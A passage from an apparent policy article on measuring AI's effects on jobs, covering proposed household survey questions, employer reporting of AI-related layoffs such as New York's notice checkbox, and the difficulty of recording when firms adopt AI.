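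In the same month, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, set out which federal sources could help researchers track AI's effects on work. The questions that the Foundation for American Innovation proposed for the household survey would record when individual workers began to use AI. Each respondent represents 3,300 people, though, so the answers would be most useful for large groups and averages over many months. Requirements that employers report AI layoffs could supply cases for investigators to follow up. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* describes one example, the checkbox on New York's layoff notices.

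These steps cover separate parts of a monitoring system, but they leave open what figure would count as a warning and who would act on it. The most urgent gap is probably the date when each firm adopts AI. Payroll tax records hold each firm's employment for the years before AI, so researchers can recover that part of the baseline later. But a manager asked in 2030 when an AI system took over the firm's customer emails may not remember, and the supplier may have replaced the system several times by then.
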